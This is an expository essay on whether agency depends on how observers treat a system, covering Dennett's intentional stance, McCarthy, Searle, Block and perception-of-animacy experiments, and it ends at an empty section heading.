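# Relational definitions of agency: when people treat a system as an agent, and what autonomy has to do with it

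## What it means to call a system an agent or autonomous

In the broadest sense, an agent is something that acts, as a person does when jumping into a pool but not when blown in by the wind. Writers disagree about what else agency requires. Many define it by properties of the system itself, such as its beliefs and desires, its goals, or its ability to run without supervision. Others hold that a system is an agent only in relation to an observer or community that interprets it as one. If they are right, a machine may be an agent even if it can do very little alone, and may not be one even if it runs for years without help.

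Defining agency by how people treat a system is appealing because that treatment doesn't always match the system's autonomy. Bomb-disposal teams in the US military work with robots that a soldier steers from a safe distance. Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 bomb-disposal personnel for *The Quiet Professional*, and one sergeant described coaxing his robot with "C'mon honey" while he worked its controls. The control system of a nuclear reactor monitors the plant and adjusts it as conditions change, without a person directing each step. Jennings and Wooldridge, in *Applications of Intelligent Agents*, count such systems as agents, along with thermostats, but they rightly concede that the label "may seem strange". Few people would think of coaxing a reactor's control system, though it needs far less direction from its operators than the robot does.

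### Agents in philosophy and in computing

Philosophers usually start from intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* credits Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson with the "standard conception", on which a being is an agent if it can act intentionally. Something done unintentionally also counts as an action, but only because of something the agent did intentionally. For example, if you turn on a light and unintentionally alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is your action because you did it by intentionally turning on the light.

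Davidson's work also laid the groundwork for a theory of intentional action, on which an action is intentional only if the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions make it reasonable from the agent's own point of view and also cause it. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on how to assess agency in AI systems, gives the example of someone who turns on the light to get to the fridge because she wants to eat and believes the fridge is in the kitchen. Her mental states must also cause the action in the right way. If the thought of food excites her so much that she stumbles against the switch, her desire has caused the light to go on, but she has not turned it on intentionally.

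Some critics of this standard theory think an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason. Others find the theory too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues for a "minimal agency" that even bacteria have, since a bacterium regulates its interactions with its surroundings and keeps itself alive without representing any goal. For machines, the hard question is what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Realists require inner states with the right content, while instrumentalists require only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system predicts what it does, which is the idea behind the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". The standard theory can therefore give an interpreter a role in determining what counts as an agent, if one accepts the instrumentalist view of belief.

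Computer scientists often require much less of an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors or a screen. Russell and Norvig describe the notion as a tool for analysing systems and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone keys in "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

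Other definitions in computing are stricter. Jennings and Wooldridge require a system to act without direct human intervention and to control its own actions and internal state. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven influential definitions and concludes that autonomy is a key property in all of them. This is a loose reading of Russell and Norvig's definition, one of the seven, which does not contain the word. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) proposes three minimum requirements that exclude a basic chatbot: a measurable effect on the environment, the pursuit of goals over several steps, and a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions.

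Bent proposes a *property definition*, in which being an agent depends only on facts about the system itself. For example, whether a program keeps a record between interactions does not depend on who is observing it. In a *relational definition*, being an agent also depends on an observer, an interpreter or a community. Russell and Norvig's wording is closer to a relational definition, although the observer matters little, since almost anything can be viewed as sensing and acting if nobody asks whether the view is helpful. Some writers seek a different definition because of this dependence on the observer. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) notes that interpretations may vary with the level of agency an observer assumes, and it instead explains agency by how a system initiates its own actions.

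### Three senses of autonomy

"Autonomy", like "agent", has no settled meaning, and three of its senses matter here. Roboticists commonly use it to mean the ability to work for a long time without a human operator. This is *operational autonomy*, and from here on "autonomy" alone refers to it. The reactor's control system has a lot of it.

Biologists and philosophers of biology use another sense, which goes back to Francisco Varela. Varela (1997) describes an organism as a circular process "whose primary effect is its own production". In a living cell, the usual example, the membrane holds the cell's chemistry together and that chemistry keeps rebuilding the membrane. This circular dependence is called *organisational closure*. The reactor's control system lacks it, because nothing the system does makes or repairs its circuits.

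In moral philosophy, autonomy means *self-governance*, or acting on aims that are one's own. *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) observes that the engineers' notion looks "oddly weak" by comparison, since engineers generally assume that a machine has a fixed goal, whereas a self-governing being decides its own goal. A smoker governs herself in this sense when she craves a cigarette, asks herself whether she wants that craving to determine what she does, and decides that she does not. On the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account, such desires about one's own desires separate persons from other agents.

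A system can have one kind of autonomy without the others. A patient in intensive care may depend on machines and nurses for almost everything and still decide for herself about her treatment. A bacterium has organisational closure and needs no operator, but it does not reflect on its aims.

"Autonomy" has other meanings besides these three. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* identifies six forms in the literature of that field alone. Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. They describe a dung beetle that goes through the motions of plugging its nest after someone has taken its ball of dung away. By their measure the beetle has little autonomy, though no one is operating it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats autonomy as a matter of authority and calls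 an agent autonomous when nobody retains the power to revoke or override its goals, regardless of how much it can do unaided. Under that definition, a system that runs by itself for a decade is not autonomous if its owner could change its goals at any time.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates agency from autonomy. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and autonomy as the extent to which a system's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement. The paper compares two imaginary AI agents. One can use only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background and does large volumes of sums unsupervised. The other has many tools and stops to ask its user for feedback. The paper rates the second agent as having more agency but less autonomy than the first.

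"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats autonomy as a choice that developers make. Its scale has five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the level can change while the system's abilities stay the same, the paper gives one agent, with the same model, tools and computer throughout, the same research question at each level. When the user is an operator, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work, and the user comments on it.

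This is a good reason not to infer a system's agency from its autonomy, but it supports a relational view less strongly than it might seem to. The calculator agent still has some agency in the comparison. Its agency is low because it has few tools, which doesn't depend on an observer. Feng and colleagues also broaden the word "intention" to cover any impetus for action, so that it can apply to software, and a philosopher who holds the standard theory could reject that definition.

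Plenty of current research does not separate agency from autonomy. *Active Inference* calls autonomy and intentionality "somewhat" interchangeable when they describe an action. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only component of agency that its experiments vary. The design is legitimate, but the results cannot show whether varying another component would have changed people's judgements more.

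### What treating something as an agent involves

*Intention* and *intentionality* are easily confused. An intention is a state of aiming at something, such as the intention to eat. Intentionality, as philosophers of mind use the term, is the property of being about something. Every intention has intentionality, since it is about what one means to do, but so does the belief that the fridge is in the kitchen, which doesn't aim at anything. Dennett's intentional stance takes its name from this wider notion and ascribes beliefs as well as desires. Psychologists who ask whether people see intention in a moving shape are asking about aims. Writers on AI often say "intentionality" when they mean acting on purpose, as *Active Inference* does.

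People can treat a thing as an agent in several ways. They can explain or predict what it does by attributing goals and beliefs to it, as when a chess player says the computer wants to trade queens. They can address it by greeting it, pleading with it or giving it orders, expecting it to understand. They can also hold it answerable by blaming it, thanking it or demanding that it account for what it did.

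These forms need not go together. The sergeant addressed his robot, but another of Carpenter's interviewees said that an operator's attitudes can be seen in how a robot works, which puts responsibility for the robot's conduct on a human. Someone may also predict a chess program's moves by its goals for an entire game without ever blaming it for winning.

Whether people treat a system as an agent also depends on when one asks. Takayama (2011), in *Perspectives on agency*, distinguishes what people perceive while dealing with a robot from what they believe on reflection. One of Carpenter's interviewees expressed both in a single answer, saying that a destroyed robot had "given its life" and that it was "just a machine, a tool". Anyone who claims that people treat a system as an agent should therefore specify the form of treatment and whether it persists on reflection.

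### Three strengths of the claim

The thesis that agency depends on interpretation, and that autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency, has three versions that differ in strength. The *psychological* claim is that people treat things as agents regardless of how autonomous those things are. The *pragmatic* claim is that doing so is often useful, for instance because it yields good predictions with little effort. The *constitutive* claim is that being an agent consists in being treated as one, or in being open to interpretation as one.

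People sometimes treat a system as an agent even when it lacks substantial autonomy, as when a soldier coaxes a robot that he is steering himself. Autonomy is also not enough to make people treat a system as an agent, since a control system can run itself while everyone around it regards it as equipment. Twenty-three interviews would be weak evidence of how often soldiers talk to their robots, but one real case is enough to refute a universal rule. Such cases do not show whether more autonomy makes people more likely to treat a system as an agent.

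The pragmatic claim needs different evidence, because someone must compare the agent description with the alternatives to see which works better. Russell and Norvig judge that describing a pocket calculator as an agent does not help. Where the description does help, its usefulness does not by itself make it true. For example, a builder can lay good foundations by treating the ground as flat, although the Earth is round.

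The examples alone cannot establish the constitutive claim. Even if soldiers treat the robot as an agent and nobody treats the reactor's control system as one, it does not follow that the robot is an agent or that the control system is not. The robot shows that agency does not require autonomy only if whatever people treat as an agent is one. To conclude from the control system that autonomy is not enough for agency, one must assume that whatever people do not treat as an agent is not one. A person could accept either assumption and reject the other.

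If agency consists in being *open* to interpretation as an agent, it matters little that nobody happens to interpret the control system that way. An engineer could describe it as wanting to keep the temperature within limits and believing that the reactor is running hot, and might predict its behavior quite well. The control system may then be an agent, in which case it is not an example of autonomy without agency.

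A case of agency without autonomy, or of autonomy without agency, does not show that agency is relational, because one can also hold a property definition and deny that autonomy is necessary or sufficient. On a realist reading of the standard theory, an apprentice whose master must approve every cut of the saw is still an agent, because her beliefs and desires cause what she does. A control system without beliefs or desires is not an agent, however long it runs. Other property definitions make autonomy a condition. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* (Jackson and Williams, 2021) lists autonomy, interactivity and adaptability as the three criteria for agency. The minimal agency of Barandiaran and colleagues requires something close to organisational closure, which would exclude both the robot and the control system.

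Those who treat agency as a property of the system itself sometimes rely on people's judgements too. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot define agency, partly because most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent. But this only describes how people classify thermostats, and Jennings and Wooldridge classify them as agents. Deciding which side is right requires a premise connecting what people are willing to call an agent with what is one.

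## The intentional stance: predicting a thing by treating it as rational

Dennett (1971) argued in *Intentional Systems* that someone playing chess against a computer has the best hope of predicting its next move if they treat it as a rational opponent that is trying to win. He called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*, and anything on which it works an *intentional system*. This definition is explicitly relational, because whether something counts as an intentional system depends on the strategies of whoever wants to predict or explain what it does.

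Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, claiming that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by taking the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He returned to the theory in a handbook chapter, *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). On the standard theory of action, an agent is something that acts because of what it believes and wants. If being predictable in this way is all it takes to have beliefs and desires, then it is most, though not all, of what it takes to be an agent.

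### From beliefs and desires to a prediction

The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will do what best serves those wants given those beliefs. Dennett gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting to its left and cheese to its right. The mouse ought to believe that both are there, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive, so the predictor expects it to go right. The predictor doesn't need to know anything about the mouse's brain or previous training.

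*True Believers* gives rules for which beliefs and desires a thing ought to have. The basic rule for beliefs is to ascribe all the truths that are relevant to the thing's interests and that its experience has made available. A person in a crowded room could count how many people wear glasses, but if the number doesn't matter to her, the rule ascribes no belief about it to her. For desires, the predictor starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever the thing believes to be a means to these. More specific desires usually require language. For example, nobody could credit someone with wanting a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy without hearing him order it.

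People also believe falsehoods and reason badly, and the rules allow for both. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man might believe something false because Jones told him it was true, and he knows that Jones is clever and had no wish to deceive him. The predictor first assumes that the thing is perfectly rational, then assumes less rationality when its behaviour shows flaws in its reasoning.

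An observer has to work out beliefs and desires together. A man standing under a tree may believe that it is raining, but his standing there is evidence of this only if he wants to stay dry. Dennett accepts this circularity but thinks it isn't vicious, because a creature's needs and the regularities in its behaviour limit which combinations of beliefs and desires are plausible, and because natural selection tends to produce creatures that respond sensibly to their surroundings.

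### A chess program's next move

There are two other ways to predict the chess computer. Someone taking the *physical stance* would measure the machine's physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through its circuits to the printed reply. This would work in principle, but Dennett calls it a "pointless and herculean labor", because the number of relevant variables is overwhelming. People normally take the physical stance towards a computer only when something has gone wrong. Only this stance lets them predict that the machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in, or fail because there is flood water inside it.

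From the *design stance*, one ignores the physics and assumes that the machine will do what its makers designed it to do. For a chess computer, this means following the program's instructions by hand. The prediction will be right unless the machine breaks down, and it will include the program's blunders, because one follows the flawed instructions along with the rest. This takes much less work than predicting from the physics, but it is still a lot of work. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict this way.

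The intentional stance takes the least work of the three. To predict a chess computer's move, one only has to work out the best move, given the rules, the position and the goal of checkmate. For instance, the computer will not take a knight if it "knows" that doing so would lose its rook. This method seldom identifies a single move, but in most positions only about half a dozen of the legal moves have any merit. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimated that the stance can usually rule out ninety per cent of the legal moves.

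The intentional stance can't predict departures from good play. Someone who assumes that the program will find the best move can't foresee a bug that makes it throw away its queen. The prediction also depends on what information the program has, which may include the fact that its opponent can't see four moves ahead. It depends on the predictor's own skill too. Dennett mentioned in 1971 that he might be worse than the computer at finding the best move, and chess programs now play far better than any human. A person who takes the intentional stance towards one will therefore often fail to predict its next move, though she can predict with great confidence that it will win.

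Dennett recommends the intentional stance to someone playing against the computer, the design stance to someone redesigning it and the physical stance to someone repairing it, and he sees no inconsistency in one person switching between them. The reason for adopting the intentional stance is practical. The thing behaves sensibly enough that assuming it is rational gives useful predictions, and the other stances take too much work. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* makes a similar case for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. It calls the stance the best available tool for explaining their behaviour and points out that researchers who experiment on them already describe them in terms of beliefs and intentions.

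### Lecterns and thermostats

If successful prediction is enough to make something an agent, everything may seem to count as one. Dennett raises this problem himself, using the example of the lectern in his lecture room. If we treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we will predict that it stays put, and it does.

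Dennett excludes the lectern because describing it as having beliefs and desires adds nothing. Everybody already knew that it wouldn't move, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit. With the mouse, the predictor has independent grounds for ascribing beliefs and desires, and uses them to predict which way it will go. Things can meet this requirement to different degrees, and even lightning meets it to a small extent. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes takes a second-best path, and this description helped the electrician work out how to protect an underground water pump.

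A thermostat is a borderline case. Someone who knows nothing about its mechanism may find it useful to say that it turns off the boiler because it believes the room has reached the right temperature, but an engineer doesn't need that explanation. Dennett also doubts that the thermostat's beliefs are about anything very definite. The same device, connected to a different sensor and switch, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it makes its states about heat in particular.

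Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat step by step. Engineers give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. They let it choose its fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without rebuilding it, and makes it more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of the particular room it heats. Dennett finds "no magic moment" in the series at which real belief begins.

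In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy is more willing to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat. He considers ascribing a belief to a machine *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribes three beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He doesn't ascribe to it any beliefs about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

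McCarthy admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly as a provocation. He argues that ascribing them is legitimate because they meet the conditions he would set for any ascription of belief. They are consistent, they arise from observation and they lead to action that serves the goal. He also prefers the simplest ascription that accounts for what a thing does, so he ascribes no beliefs to a stone, and the same rule would exclude the lectern.

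He does claim one modest benefit, which is that the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, however they measure temperature. This is a weaker argument for belief than it looks, because design-stance descriptions also leave out the mechanism. "It turns the heat on when the room is too cold" fits every thermostat too, and it is at least as short as the description with beliefs.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a principled reason for drawing the line above the thermostat. He considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A physiologist looking only at mechanisms would probably find nothing that was common to all these episodes but absent from the rest of the animal's behaviour. Their common feature is that the animal was after food. A simple thermostat has one input and one response,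 connected by a single mechanism, so the mechanism already accounts for everything that a goal would explain. This "unity condition" captures much of what seems right about Dennett's gradual series, and it gives a clearer reason why variety of behaviour should matter.

### Autonomy and the test

Dennett's test is whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system helps to predict it. Operational autonomy, or how long the system can run without a person, plays no part in the test. His main example, the chess computer, does nothing until its opponent moves. He also suspects that even the cleverest engineers can't think clearly about a device as complex as a remote-controlled space probe without describing it as trying, wanting and avoiding. An alarm clock can run unattended for months, but a glance at its face is enough to predict from the design stance when it will ring.

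A chess computer also lacks autonomy in the other two senses. It does not produce or repair its own parts, as a living cell does, and it did not choose the goal of checkmate. McCarthy adds that complexity is not the main factor either. Cars are more complex than thermostats, but he finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car.

Autonomy and intentional systems may still be related in practice. A machine that has to cope with changing conditions by itself will need several ways of reaching the same goal, and the design stance becomes unwieldy for such machines. The bomb-disposal robot, by contrast, goes to the bomb because the soldier steering it wants it to. One could predict its path equally well by ascribing the desire to reach the bomb to the robot or to the soldier, so predictive success alone doesn't settle whether the intentional system is the robot, the soldier or the two together.

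### The Martian who needs only physics

An engineer doesn't need to attribute beliefs to a thermostat, which suggests a more general worry that Dennett credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Hypothetical Martians could be so intelligent that they understand people as well as engineers understand thermostats. They could follow every particle on Wall Street and predict days in advance where the Dow Jones index will close, without thinking of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. If a thing has beliefs only because an observer of limited intelligence finds it useful to say so, then people would have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

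Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real regularity in the world. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. He could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have responded in the same way. Their calculations cover each of these cases separately, so the Martians would miss the regularity unless they also saw that all of the cases are ways of ordering 500 shares.

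He illustrates the point with a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour carrying two people, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after many calculations, including how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success with so little information would look like magic to the Martian.

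Dennett points out that the story is flawed because the Martian, by betting with the human, already treats him as someone with beliefs and a desire to win. Dennett uses this flaw to argue that creatures that observe, predict and communicate can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves, so the Martians must at least have the concept.

The reply refutes the idea that beliefs vanish whenever a clever enough observer comes along, because the pattern in how people trade shares does not depend on who is looking. But it does not show that having beliefs is nothing more than fitting such a pattern. Someone who thinks a belief is a particular kind of brain state can agree that the Martians missed the pattern and add that the brain states explain it.

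### When a pattern is real

Ten years later Dennett tried to say exactly what it means for a pattern to be "there". *Real Patterns* uses a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. One can always transmit such a picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If each row consists of ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, a much shorter message is enough. On Dennett's definition, the picture has a pattern if some description of it is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

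This allows for patterns with errors in them. Suppose nine of the dots are the wrong colour. Ten bits can pick out any of the 900 dots, so a message that gives the rule and lists the nine exceptions needs about 90 bits, plus a few for the rule. As the errors increase, the message grows until it is no shorter than a list of every dot, and there is no pattern left to describe. Beliefs and desires are a noisy pattern of this kind. We can't use them to predict everything a person does, but we can predict a great deal from little information.

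Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a simulated world invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next tick, and every other cell is off. This rule is the world's entire physics, so anyone with enough patience can predict its future perfectly from the physics alone, like the Martians.

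Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A "glider" of five cells moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy it in four ticks. In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer from such parts and run a chess program on it. One published estimate for a self-reproducing version of the machine is about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across. An observer could predict the machine's behaviour by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. If she realised that it was playing chess, she could instead work out White's best move in her head and expect the program to play it, at the risk of being wrong if the program plays badly or a stray glider wrecks the machine.

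The example improves on the Martian because every observer has access to the complete physics, but the description in terms of chess still saves an enormous amount of work. Whether it does depends on the grid, not on anyone's attitude to it. The definition also clarifies the earlier cases. "It stays where it is" describes the lectern more briefly than any story about what it wants. For the simple thermostat, the two kinds of description are about equally short, which is why people's judgements about it differ. Later writers have turned the idea into mathematical measures of how well an agent description fits a system.

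### Intrinsic and "as if" intentionality

The philosopher John Searle thought this approach confused a way of talking with a fact about minds. Murphy (2014) quotes him as saying that his thermostat perceives changes in the temperature and that his carburettor "knows" when to enrich the mixture. For Searle these are cases of *as-if* intentionality, a useful way of speaking about things that perceive and know nothing. A thirsty person has *intrinsic* intentionality, because her desire is about water regardless of what anyone says about her. Jafarov (2019), in a dissertation on Searle, lists a third kind, *derived* intentionality, which words have because people use them to mean something.

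Searle's view is a property definition, because *The Rediscovery of the Mind* counts intrinsic intentionality among the biological phenomena of the physical world. If being an agent requires intrinsic beliefs and desires, then successful prediction cannot make a thermostat or a chess computer an agent. Searle also found McCarthy's position funny. In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and being told that it had three. The story is a weak argument, since this was McCarthy's considered view and he had published his reasons for it.

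Dennett's texts contain two replies of unequal strength. In 1971 he set aside the question of whether a system really has beliefs. *Intentional Systems* defines an intentional system as one that people can predict by ascribing beliefs to it, and the predictions are the same whether one calls the ascribed states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". Searle could accept this. By 1981 Dennett was claiming that being predictable in this way is all there is to really believing something. Separating true believers from things that people merely treat as believers would, he wrote, be an endless task or else "terminated by fiat". His example of a thermostat that engineers gradually improve is meant to show why, since the thermostat becomes more and more like a person without as-if belief turning into real belief at any point.

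That argument is suggestive but not decisive. Children and adults differ even though there is no exact moment at which a child becomes an adult. Searle's distinction also depends on what produces a system's behaviour, not on how versatile the system is, and Dennett's series changes the thermostat's abilities without making it biological. But Searle still needs to explain how anyone could tell that a versatile machine lacked intrinsic intentionality. Paul Churchland, reviewing Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in the *London Review of Books*, complained that Searle's case against artificial intelligence rests on a supposed gulf between mental and physical phenomena. Anyone who doubts that gulf exists has little reason to accept the distinction.

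### The machine with a giant lookup table

Ned Block raised an objection that does not depend on biology. His 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place by keyboard within a fixed time, such as an hour, and store them all in a machine. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person for the full hour. Block thought it obvious that the machine has no intelligence of its own, since it only looks things up.

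The machine is a problem for Dennett because the intentional stance works so well on it. The easiest way to predict its replies is to ask what a sensible person who had heard the conversation so far would say. If having beliefs is just being reliably predictable in this way, then the machine has beliefs.

One reply is that nobody could build it. If a person had only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn, and took thirty turns, the table would have to cover 10<sup>90</sup> sequences of remarks, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Dennett stresses in *True Believers* that a small increase in what a system can do tends to multiply the complexity of a crude design, so anything that really talks as well as a person must have some compact and flexible way of representing the world. On this view, good conversation is excellent evidence of the right sort of inner organisation.

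Block had anticipated this point. He conceded that the machine is impossible in practice but argued that it only needs to be conceivable, because he was asking what intelligence is, not how to detect it. He seems to be right. Dennett's 1981 claim is also about what believing is, so a merely conceivable counterexample counts against it. A defender might say instead that the machine's answers are sensible because its programmers were, and that anyone who uses the stance to predict the machine is detecting the programmers' beliefs. That is plausible, but it means a system can be predictable from the intentional stance when the beliefs that explain its behaviour are somebody else's.

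Anyone who holds Dennett's view must therefore either accept that the lookup table has beliefs or add a condition about how a system must produce its behaviour. Adding that condition would make the account partly a property definition. The objection does not affect the more modest claim, since treating the machine as a rational speaker would still be the best way to predict it.

### Useful fiction or real feature

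Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could cut out a chair's centre of gravity, but it helps to predict whether the chair will tip over. *Real Patterns* reports that Peter Smith objected to the comparison because he took centres of gravity to be useful fictions, while Fred Dretske objected because he took them to be real. In reply, Dennett invented "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity but useless. He suggests that people who call centres of gravity real and the lost sock center bogus do so because centres of gravity help to describe real forces.

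Dennett calls his position "mild realism" and places it between two others. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain correspond to them. Dennett thinks this might be true, but that everyday psychology can succeed without it, just as a bird's wing can conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Richard Rorty, as Dennett describes him, held that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett objects that people can win money by using what they know of others' beliefs and desires to bet on what those others will do, whereas astrologers have made money only by selling their predictions, not by betting on them.

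His realism is mild because he allows that two patterns may be equally real and still conflict. In his example, Brown and Jones attribute mostly the same beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Over the years they predict her behaviour equally well, though their predictions succeed on different occasions, and they may even disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that even after one of them turns out to be right about that, there need be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, and the observer can then choose either interpretation.

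Readers disagree about how realist Dennett's view is. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far *Real Patterns* is committed to realism and proposes a stricter test, under which a system really has a pattern if a short program is enough to interpret it faithfully as having one. Golovko (2017), in *On D. Dennett and His Patterns*, sees antirealist assumptions in the theory. Dennett declined to choose between "realism" and "instrumentalism" because he thought his view was clearer than either label.

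*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on what the theory implies for AI safety, concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, only an objective fact about how well the stance works for a given observer. This is closer to Dennett's 1971 view than to his later one. The essay takes the Martians to show that having beliefs is partly relative to the observer's abilities, but Dennett introduced them to resist that conclusion. He wrote in *True Believers* that the decision to adopt the stance is free, but that the facts about whether it would succeed are "perfectly objective". On this later view, a soldier's fondness for a robot would not be enough to make it an intentional system.

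## What makes people see intention in a thing

People often see intention in a thing without deciding to, even when they know it has no aims. Dennett, by contrast, treats the intentional stance as something a predictor decides to adopt. *Perceived intention* is the impression that a thing is trying to bring something about, whether or not it is. Psychologists study it mainly with simple moving shapes, because a triangle has no face or familiar body, so only its movement can create the impression. Many of their experiments measure *animacy*, the impression that a thing is alive, which usually accompanies perceived intention but is distinct from it.

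### A film of two triangles and a disc

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens like a door. They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. All but one described the actions of living beings, which were people in most accounts and birds in two. In a typical account, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight. The remaining woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she ended up calling the large triangle "he".

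A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them called the large triangle aggressive, a bully or something similar. Only the first group's responses show that people see persons in the film without being told to.

A third group of 44, with the same instructions as the second, watched the film backwards. Their stories varied much more, and the comparison helped Heider and Simmel work out which movements lead to which interpretations. At one point the large triangle moves up to the small one and stops, and the small one starts moving at the moment of contact. Viewers say the large triangle hit the small one, but when the film runs backwards, the small one seems to hit the large one.

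In either direction, no one said that the door moved a shape. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, in which the shapes often move alone and the door moves only when a shape is touching it. They suggested, but did not test, that viewers would have seen the door push the triangle if the door had moved about independently and the triangle never had.

The rest of the story also affects how viewers interpret a movement. Towards the end, the large triangle follows the other two shapes around the house, and almost everyone saw a chase. When the film is played backwards, the large triangle is in front. Nine viewers of that version said definitely who was responsible for the movement. Four of them thought the other two were chasing the large triangle, and five thought it was leading them.

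These viewers may not have attributed agency to the shapes at all. Someone who says that a cartoon hero rescues his sweetheart is retelling the story and does not think that the drawing has plans. One of Heider and Simmel's participants was plainly enjoying herself when she wrote about "lovers in the two-dimensional world" and regretted missing the exact conversation. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* also raises the concern that many researchers kept using the original film for decades. Much of the later evidence therefore depends on one cartoon, whose makers described its scenes as fights and chases.

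### A dot that changes course

In *Perception of animacy from the motion of a single object*, Tremoulet and Feldman (2000) showed people one rigid object that crossed a blank background and changed speed and direction at the same moment, and asked them to rate how alive it looked. The ratings depended on how much the speed changed, how sharply the object turned, what shape it was, and whether its long axis lined up with its direction of travel.

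Tremoulet and Feldman's *Motion, context and animacy* used displays lasting three quarters of a second, in which a white circle moved near a white rectangle at constant velocity except for one sudden change. The circle looked more alive when the change sent it towards the rectangle, but not when it seemed to have bounced off. They found a similar pattern in the three experiments of *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, where ratings fell if a collision could explain the motion. A 2023 review, *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, describes this effect of context as small but significant.

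Tremoulet and Feldman propose that people see life in movement that would be unlikely for a lifeless object in that setting. A ball that changes direction in empty space seems to have an inner source of energy, which it would not need if it had hit a wall. Other findings in the review fit this explanation. Dots moving upwards look alive more often than dots moving downwards at the same speed, and fast dots look more alive than slow ones even when their speed is constant, perhaps because friction ought to have slowed them.

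Unpredictable movement only partly explains why something looks alive. Westfall, in *Perceiving Agency*, points out that a plastic bag blowing in the wind can move unpredictably without looking alive, while a person walking down the street looks alive and is easy to predict. A dog looks alive even when it is asleep. Movement is one cue among several, and knowing what causes it can stop an observer from treating it as a sign of life.

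### Apparent autonomy

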